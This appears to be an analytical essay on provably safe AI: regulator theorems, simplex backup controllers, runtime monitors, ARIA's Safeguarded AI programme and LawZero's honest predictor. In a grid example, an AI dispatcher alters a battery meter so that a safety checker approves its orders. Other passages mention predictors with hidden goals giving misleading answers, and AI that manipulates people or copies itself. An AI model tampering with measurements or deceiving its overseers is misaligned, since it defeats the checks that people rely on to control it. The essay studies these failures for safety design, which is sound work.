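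Conant and Ashby (1970) went further in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, but the title overstates what they proved. In their theorem, the system's state S and the regulator's action R together determine an outcome Z. The best regulator makes Z as predictable as possible, which they define as minimising its entropy. If a regulator sometimes produced one outcome and sometimes another from the same state, it could make Z more predictable by always choosing whichever of the two was more common overall, so it would not be the best. Under the best regulator, each state must therefore lead to a single outcome. If several actions produce that outcome, the regulator can drop all but one of them, and its action is then a fixed function of the state.

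Conant and Ashby call a regulator with this property a model of the system. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) objects that a device that merely copies its input would qualify. Conant and Ashby's proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly.

Wentworth then looked for conditions under which a regulator must store a model. Suppose a grid controller reads its sensors at five o'clock but does not learn until six which decision it has to make, such as which station to start or whether to close a line for repair. Until then, it keeps only a summary of the readings. Wentworth assumes that the controller decides optimally and keeps as little information as possible. He also assumes that whenever two sets of readings support different beliefs about the grid, the controller would choose differently in at least one of the possible decisions. Under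 these assumptions, the summary must be equivalent to the full probability distribution over the grid's states, given the readings. A thermostat needs no such summary because it faces the same decision every time and makes it immediately.

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a related result about information in 2004, which *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* illustrates with headphones. Earplugs reduce noise without any information about the sound. Noise-cancelling headphones reduce it further by measuring the sound and playing its inverse. In general, the reduction in entropy satisfies

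ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A),

where ΔH_blind is the most that any controller could achieve without measuring anything, and I(X; A) is the information that the controller's action A carries about the state X. Each extra bit of order requires at least one bit of information, though having the information does not guarantee the result.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. These beliefs may be trivial, as with a doorstop, which works just by being there.

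Their definition of a good regulator is more useful for safety than the theorem itself. A regulator is good if it keeps the system within some set of acceptable states once the system is inside that set. To prove this, a verifier only has to show that each state in the set leads to a state in the set under any disturbance the model allows. The guarantee then covers any number of steps, although the verifier has checked only one step ahead. Model error still adds up, so the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ falls as before.

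### Designs with a short horizon

The simplest way to use feedback in planning is to replan often. A dispatcher can plan the next hour in 12 five-minute steps, carry out only the first, measure the grid and plan again. Suppose the model's estimate of demand falls another 10 megawatts short with each step. A plan for the whole hour would be 120 megawatts short by the end, but replanning after each step would keep the error from growing much beyond 10. Like short rollouts, replanning does not help with consequences beyond the hour.

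A runtime monitor, which checks for events that the model does not allow, has to raise the alarm early enough for the backup to act. If an error doubles every second and the monitor reacts when the error reaches a quarter of the limit, the backup has two seconds. Halving the threshold adds only one second and causes more false alarms.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest another option, which is to approve a policy for a fixed term. Ammann notes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a shorter term is easier to verify but leaves less time to verify the next one. If it takes 90 minutes to check an hour's policy, hourly approval cannot keep up. The system also needs a safe fallback if the term ends without a new approval. Simply stopping would work for a chess program but not for a program that controls a power grid, because customers keep drawing power.

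The simplex design deals with this by keeping a simpler backup controller ready, so nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is safe. Before each action by the advanced controller, a checker tests whether the system will stay in a recoverable state, one from which the backup can still bring it to safety. If it might not, the backup takes over before the action happens. In the black-box version that Ammann describes, the checker looks at least two steps ahead and needs no knowledge of how the advanced controller works.

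### One line failure, step by step

In an invented grid, a large battery covers any shortfall in supply and so keeps the frequency within its limits. The backup controller can turn on gas turbines, which take ten minutes to start and supply 300 megawatts. According to the world model, the shortfall never exceeds 300 megawatts. A shortfall that large drains 25 megawatt-hours (MWh) from the battery every five minutes, so with the turbines off, the grid is recoverable if the battery holds at least 50 MWh. This example assumes that checking an order takes no time, so looking one step ahead is enough.

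| Time | Battery | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18:00 | 90 MWh | The AI dispatcher leaves the turbines off. At worst, the battery will hold 65 MWh at 18:05, so the checker allows this. A line then fails, causing a shortfall of 240 megawatts. |
| 18:05 | 70 MWh | The AI dispatcher proposes to wait for more wind. The battery could fall to 45 MWh by 18:10, so the checker refuses and the backup starts the turbines. |
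| 18:15 | 30 MWh | The turbines reach full power. They cover the shortfall, and the remaining 60 megawatts recharge the battery. |
| 19:00 | 75 MWh | The battery can again lose 25 MWh and still hold 50, so the AI dispatcher can take over. |

At 18:05 the checker uses only the battery's charge, the largest possible shortfall and the turbines' starting time, so it works even though nobody knows whether the wind will pick up. If the wind does pick up, the operator has burned some gas unnecessarily. A more capable AI dispatcher would not make the check harder, as long as the dispatcher could affect the battery only through its orders.

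### When feedback fails

A feedback controller can correct an error only after it occurs. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow. If its blood cools, its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the temperature has fallen. When icy air blows past the cow, however, nerves in the skin sense the cold and its blood gets warmer without cooling first. Conant and Ashby call control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior". It is useless on its own against irreversible harm, such as a death, because the harm can't be corrected. The controller must respond to something that changes earlier, as the checker does when it watches the battery instead of waiting for the frequency to fall, so someone has to know in advance which early signs matter.

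Kostina and colleagues prove that a fixed delay leaves the minimum data rate unchanged but multiplies the error by a for every step of delay. An error that doubles every second grows about a thousandfold during a ten-second delay. X can become that large in the equation, but a real generator would have disconnected long before. Delay also matters in slower processes. If infections double every three days and reports take two weeks, an outbreak is about 25 times as large as in the latest report.

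A controller can compensate for delay by calculating its corrections in advance. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) uses this approach to control chaotic systems that move too fast to measure and correct within one cycle. Calculating a correction one or more cycles ahead makes prediction necessary again, and in a chaotic system each extra cycle makes the prediction less accurate.

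Feedback also cannot correct a growing error that nobody measures. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, prove that the threshold in the data-rate theorem applies to sensors too. If the measurements carry less information about the growing modes than is needed to stabilize them, the error grows without limit, even if the controller is a superintelligence. For example, if an AI dispatcher steadies the grid by draining a town's reservoir and nobody measures the water level, controlling the grid's frequency better will not stop the reservoir from running dry.

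The backup also has a world model, which can be wrong. If two lines had failed at 18:00 and caused a shortfall of 400 megawatts, the battery would have run out after 13.5 minutes, just before the turbines were ready. The checker would still have followed its rules correctly. A runtime monitor could have detected immediately that the shortfall was above 300 megawatts, but this helps only if another response is available, such as disconnecting some customers.

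The last problem arises when the system under control can change the measurements. If someone puts a small heater next to a thermostat, the thermostat reads 20 degrees while the rest of the room freezes. If an AI dispatcher could alter the battery's meter, it could make the meter show 75 MWh all evening, and the checker would approve its orders even with an empty battery because the reading would no longer depend on the charge. A second meter that the AI system cannot reach would help, but the guarantee would then depend on that isolation. Anthropic wrongly made a similar assumption about its sealed test network.

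### Simple guards

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards that are simple enough for engineers to understand completely. Their example is automatic emergency braking, which uses a basic sensor such as radar and the well-known physics of a braking car. Engineers can give strong assurance for it in narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. Because the guard has its own sensor and model, it can still work when the car's main model of its surroundings is wrong.

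Such a guard can also brake unnecessarily, brake too hard or cause a rear-end collision, and it does nothing about other hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding a third system between the guard and the main one. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would stop the car at the last moment. The middle system, which uses machine learning with a different model from the main system's, might detect a possible hazard earlier and change lanes. Its job is to make emergency braking rarer, so it does not have to be reliable enough to ensure safety.

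This approach is convincing for hazards that engineers can list and detect with a simple sensor such as radar, but no such sensor exists for a harm like voter manipulation. The approach also gets harder as the list of hazards grows, because several emergency systems running at once may cause too many false alarms. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a selector that decides which systems should be active, but the selector itself will probably need machine learning. They also acknowledge that it is difficult to show how much a second, different system helps in any particular case.

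### Side effects that nobody can track

Some critics argue that no feedback system could keep a very advanced AI safe. Every piece of its hardware affects its surroundings in countless small ways. Its sensors and models are finite, so it can track only a tiny fraction of these effects, and any hardware it adds to track more has effects of its own. Because some small effects grow large, the critics conclude that the AI cannot keep the total effect within limits that people can survive.

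An AI system cannot track all its side effects, but a refrigerator cannot either, and it still keeps food cold. The data-rate theorem shows that a controller needs information only about deviations that grow, and many small effects die out or average out. Even effects that grow are not always harmful. The warm air from a data centre may eventually change the day on which a storm arrives, but it does not make storms more frequent or more severe.

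The argument is stronger when the specification is as broad as "nobody is harmed". Nobody has a list of all the ways small changes to a society can grow, and engineers are unlikely to install a sensor for an effect they have not thought of. Refrigerators had such an effect. For decades, chemicals leaked from many of them and damaged the ozone layer. The damage built up slowly enough for scientists to discover it and governments to phase the chemicals out. Controlling a harm that doubles every ten years takes little more than a tenth of a bit of information per year, but someone has to be measuring the harm while it is still reversible.

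## Whether adequate models can be built before superintelligence

People who want to control AI with world models may have only a few years to build them, because the models have to be ready before the AI systems that make them necessary. By comparison, scientists had decades to discover what leaking refrigerators did to the ozone layer. AI could speed up the modelling, but that won't help if only a superintelligence can do it well enough.

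### Help from narrower AI

Dickson expects AI to get better at proofs but not to transform modelling. Experts have spent millions of hours on problems such as simulating cells and mapping brains, and Dickson thinks AI at the level of a human expert would only add more experts. Major help would then have to come from superintelligence, but the models are needed before superintelligence exists.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, were far more optimistic. They argued that advanced AI would soon make provably safe systems feasible by automating verification and helping people understand the inner workings of neural networks. Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes AI assistants that help experts write models. An assistant could suggest equations and look for consequences of the model that would surprise the expert. For example, if a grid model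 let a gas turbine reach full power in one second, the assistant could flag this so that the engineer could add the missing start-up time. Ammann does not want AI to write whole models unsupervised, because it might make mistakes or deceive its users, so experts would still audit the result.

Dickson's argument from expert hours is weaker than it looks, because ten thousand copies of an AI system working around the clock would put in ten million hours in six weeks. But the copies would still need data. Dickson cites a Google project that took years to map one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would produce 1.4 million petabytes, and faster thinking does not by itself speed up the scanning. Few guarantees need a map of a brain, but any model that depends on something nobody has measured has the same problem.

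Auditing could also cause delays. Ammann's 2026 programme thesis cites an AI model that rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. If an engineer can check 200 lines of a world model per hour, a 16,000-line world model would take two working weeks to check. If AI wrote one every working day, ten engineers would have to check them full-time. They would also need to know whether each line is true of the grid, which they cannot learn from the code.

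The models do not have to be ready for every possible superintelligence. Ammann's 2025 reply covers AI systems that are too dangerous to use directly, for instance because they could manipulate people or copy themselves across the internet, but cannot yet discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. It is uncertain how long AI will stay in that range, but the period could be very short if AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, as the AI Futures Project thinks possible.

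### Models of people

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a general AI. Their plan is therefore circular for any specification that depends on what people will do, because proving that one general AI is safe would first require another whose predictions the modellers could trust. No expert could audit that second AI line by line. Language models can already imitate people's survey answers fairly well, so the harder part now is auditing the model.

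Dalrymple and colleagues try to avoid the circularity with nondeterministic models, which only list what people might do. Suppose a town has 100,000 households, each with a main fuse that limits it to 15 kilowatts. We can calculate without any psychology that the town can never draw more than 1,500 megawatts, even if an AI system persuades everyone to turn on their ovens at once. But if the town's evening peak is normally 200 megawatts, an operator who relied on this bound would need more than seven times the usual capacity. A tighter bound requires the assumption that households will not all act together, and a dispatcher that sets prices could make that assumption false.

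Persuasion is harder still. If the model assumes that a person might do anything after reading a message, a verifier can approve the message only if nothing that person could do would violate the specification. An employer can sometimes arrange this, for example by requiring two engineers to turn keys in separate rooms to switch off a safety device. Persuading one engineer is then not enough to switch it off, but the proof fails if the AI system can write to both.

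Nondeterministic models of people give useful guarantees where someone can limit what people are able to do. They are almost useless for a specification such as "the AI system does not manipulate voters", because an election must leave voters free to choose any candidate on the ballot.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to test the approach in practice. According to Ammann, its original 2024 thesis had two aims. One was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The other was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", which check its outputs before they affect the world.

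ARIA (2025) planned to build these gatekeepers by combining scientific world models with proofs. As of April 2025, nine British teams were to develop methods for giving AI systems quantitative guarantees in critical applications (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). ARIA also planned to give one organisation £18 million for the machine learning. Powerful AI would stay inside a secure facility and produce narrower AI applications, each with a guarantee for its own context of use.

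ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, gave the reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. The skills the award was meant to develop now seemed likely to appear in ordinary AI models anyway, and Dalrymple thought ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. The money went to a toolkit for writing and checking formal models and proofs.

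In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann's programme explained that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI that has to pass through it, and someone who can download a dangerous model can run it without a gatekeeper.

Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. The new thesis, published in May 2026, calls timely international consensus on gatekeepers "less likely" and aims to make society more resilient instead. The programme is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple had suggested, as a first demonstration, a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, which now communicate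 over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

The change of course is not evidence that world models of physical systems fail, since ARIA cancelled the second round before anyone could try. But some of the approach's leading advocates, who had funding and a deadline at the end of 2027, chose to start with software. Physical systems can need a lot of groundwork. In one of the earlier projects, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes they described. By November 2026 the team was working with industrial partners to build and test applications, but the programme's summary of the project mentioned no guarantee for a working supply chain.

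For fields such as epidemiology, climate and economics, the thesis suggests that verifiers may have to check a model's consistency instead of its correctness. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 cases, and infections double every three days in one model and every five in another. After three days the models predict 200 and about 150 cases, and incomplete reporting may hide which is closer. After 30 days they predict 102,400 and 6,400. Both models are consistent, so a checker would pass both, and a hospital would still not know how many beds to prepare. The check can catch contradictions, such as a patient who recovers before being infected, but a guarantee about the real outbreak also requires the model to be correct.

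### Proofs have a checker

AI's progress in proving theorems has removed one of the main obstacles. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) reported that in July 2024 many researchers in the field thought AI was about two years from proving theorems at a PhD level. By October 2026 AI had gone well beyond that level, producing a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Verified software has also become easier to produce. Tegmark (2025), in a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI's success rate at automatic verification rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year. AI succeeded at generating verified code 82 percent of the time in the programming language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean.

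AI became better than most experts at proofs while remaining weaker at other things, and the same could happen with modelling. This is a problem for Dickson's argument, which treats AI as roughly equal to a human expert until it becomes superintelligent.

One reason to expect slower progress in modelling, though, is that no program can check a world model the way a small trusted program can check a proof. The proof checker gives the AI system feedback on whether its proof is correct, and Dalrymple notes that this feedback is hard to cheat because a proof has to cover every case, not only the ones in a test. A grid model, by contrast, can run without errors and be consistent with the engineering literature but be wrong about how customers will respond to a new tariff.

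ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) gives some direct evidence on whether AI can discover how an unfamiliar system works. Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha built Albert, a team of AI agents that proposes hypotheses and tests them with simulated laboratory instruments. They put Albert into five virtual worlds, including a chemistry, an ecology and a physics world, whose hidden laws were unlike those on Earth, so it could not recall the answers from its training data. Results improved sharply with the AI models of the six months before June 2026, while more elaborate software around the models hardly helped. Results also varied widely between worlds and between models.

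Albert's results are good evidence that AI can find rules it has never seen. They are much weaker evidence about a power grid, because experiments in a simulated world take only moments and its makers know the right answer. A guarantee also requires more reliability than a good scientific theory does. A law that fails once in 1,000 steps may be an impressive discovery, but it supports only a 75 percent chance of getting through a single day of grid operation without a failure. The video generators that Li and colleagues tested, by contrast, could not even show a lamp swinging normally until they had extra training.

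### LawZero's honest predictor

LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, is trying an approach that doesn't require people to write or read the world model. Its planned system, Scientist AI, would learn to estimate the probability of events, including the probability that another AI system's action causes harm. Like the Bayesian guardrails in Bengio's earlier work, it would block actions that seemed too risky. The new danger is that a neural network able to predict people and societies might develop its own goals and give misleading answers to pursue them.

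*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that careful training can keep a predictor from developing a hidden agenda, and LawZero summarises the argument in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The system learns to treat "someone claimed X" and "X is true" as different statements, so that it can explain what people write without adopting their aims. Training also never rewards it for the effects of its answers. LawZero intends this to remove the kind of incentive that could lead a bank's forecasting system to push borrowers into default. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to give many dishonest answers that fit together. Training gives it no reason to do so and penalises the inaccurate probabilities those answers would require. LawZero therefore concludes that a dangerous predictor is extremely unlikely if the full paper's assumptions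 hold.

LawZero says the argument covers only hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger AI agents built on top of the predictor. Honest mistakes are a large part of why outcomes are hard to guarantee. A predictor that has never encountered a certain kind of cyberattack might honestly give it a 0.1 percent chance of success when the true chance is 10 percent. LawZero's method could make an AI-built world model much more trustworthy, but people would still have to compare its predictions with events.

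That comparison has barely begun. In July 2026, LawZero proposed experiments to test its assumptions. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November.

### A bet about a lock

A mechanical lock would be a much smaller test of whether proofs can cover a physical object under attack. Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest, among other projects, making a lock that provably nobody can pick. Hatfield-Dodds called this a "beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet that nobody would succeed. One of Dalrymple's co-authors accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. At those odds, the co-author profits on average if the chance of winning is above one in eleven.

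Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has produced a formally verified lock design, proved that nobody can pick the lock mechanically, and made at least three copies. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and lock pickers must be able to study it in advance. If such a lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an attempt succeeds, and the co-author wins if the attempts fail.

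With less than four weeks left before the first deadline, nobody appears to have announced such a lock, so Hatfield-Dodds will probably win. His win would show that a project that advocates considered useful, and that relies on centuries-old physics, did not get done in more than two years. It would not show that the lock is impossible, because he also wins if nobody seriously tries. Much of the difficulty is in defining "pick". A robot arm that takes the key from its owner's pocket presumably does not count, but a strange new tool that works through the keyhole probably should, and the model has to cover every such tool.

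### Five domains compared

The prospects for a useful model depend heavily on what it has to describe.

| Domain | Understanding | Data | Attackers | Time to test a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | People wrote the rules, though hardware can surprise them | Tests on demand | Many, but often limited to known digital channels | Minutes to weeks |
| Power grids | Good for equipment, weaker for weather and customers | Years of recordings, few blackouts | Can attack the software or the equipment | Seconds for a breaker, years for rare weather |
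| Biology | Good for some molecules, patchy for whole bodies | Growing, but experiments are costly | Can design a sequence to pass a known test | Days for cells, years for delayed effects |
| Economies | Weak, partly because people react to forecasts | One history with few crises | Can profit from any fixed rule | Years to decades |
| Human persuasion | Very weak for individuals | Many conversations, few records of later harm | The AI system itself may be one | Minutes for a reply, years for a changed belief |

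Software is ahead of the other domains on every count, which supports ARIA's decision to start there. Secure software also helps protect the other domains, since an attacker who cannot break into a grid's computers has fewer ways to cause a blackout. However, it does not stop an authorised AI dispatcher from giving a harmful order.

A narrow specification can make a problem in biology easier to model. For example, a specification that limits a DNA synthesis machine to approved sequences requires no model of the human body. Dickson points out that a buyer would still have to know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using cryptographic certificates and tamper-resistant hardware for this. A specification for a whole laboratory is much harder, and Hatfield-Dodds asks how it could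 block unsafe outcomes without also blocking valuable research.

### Experiments that take a winter

Some tests of a model depend on events that more intelligence cannot speed up. A grid operator who wants to know whether a model handles cold, windless weeks has to wait for such weeks to occur. Likewise, a one-year trial will not show that a drug damages the liver after five years unless researchers find an early sign of the damage. Dalrymple cited faster feedback in information technology as one reason ARIA turned to cybersecurity.

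In many cases, a more capable AI would design better experiments, so fewer would be needed. Suppose 1,000 possible laws could explain how a material behaves. Testing them one at a time could take 999 experiments, or about 19 years at one a week. If each experiment rules out half of the remaining laws, ten are enough, and they take ten weeks. But if each experiment has to last a winter and depends on the result of the one before, even those ten take ten years.

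Researchers can also run tests in parallel. The three million error-free steps that take 28 years on one grid would take about three and a half months on 100 similar grids. The grids would have to be similar enough to compare but not all exposed to the same heat wave, and a test that short would still miss at least one season.

Engineers can make some materials age faster in tests. By a common rule of thumb, electrical insulation ages about twice as fast for every ten degrees hotter it gets, so a test at 40 degrees above normal fits ten years of ageing into about seven and a half months. The test works only if heat speeds up the same chemical process that causes failures in normal use, and that assumption is itself part of the world model. Nobody knows a similar way to speed up a recession or a child's development.

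If AI surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a grid project that starts in December 2026 will have data from one complete winter by then. The grid may also change while the modellers are collecting data. A model of household electricity use built on three winters of records could be out of date by the time it is ready if AI agents have begun to decide when people's cars charge and heaters run.
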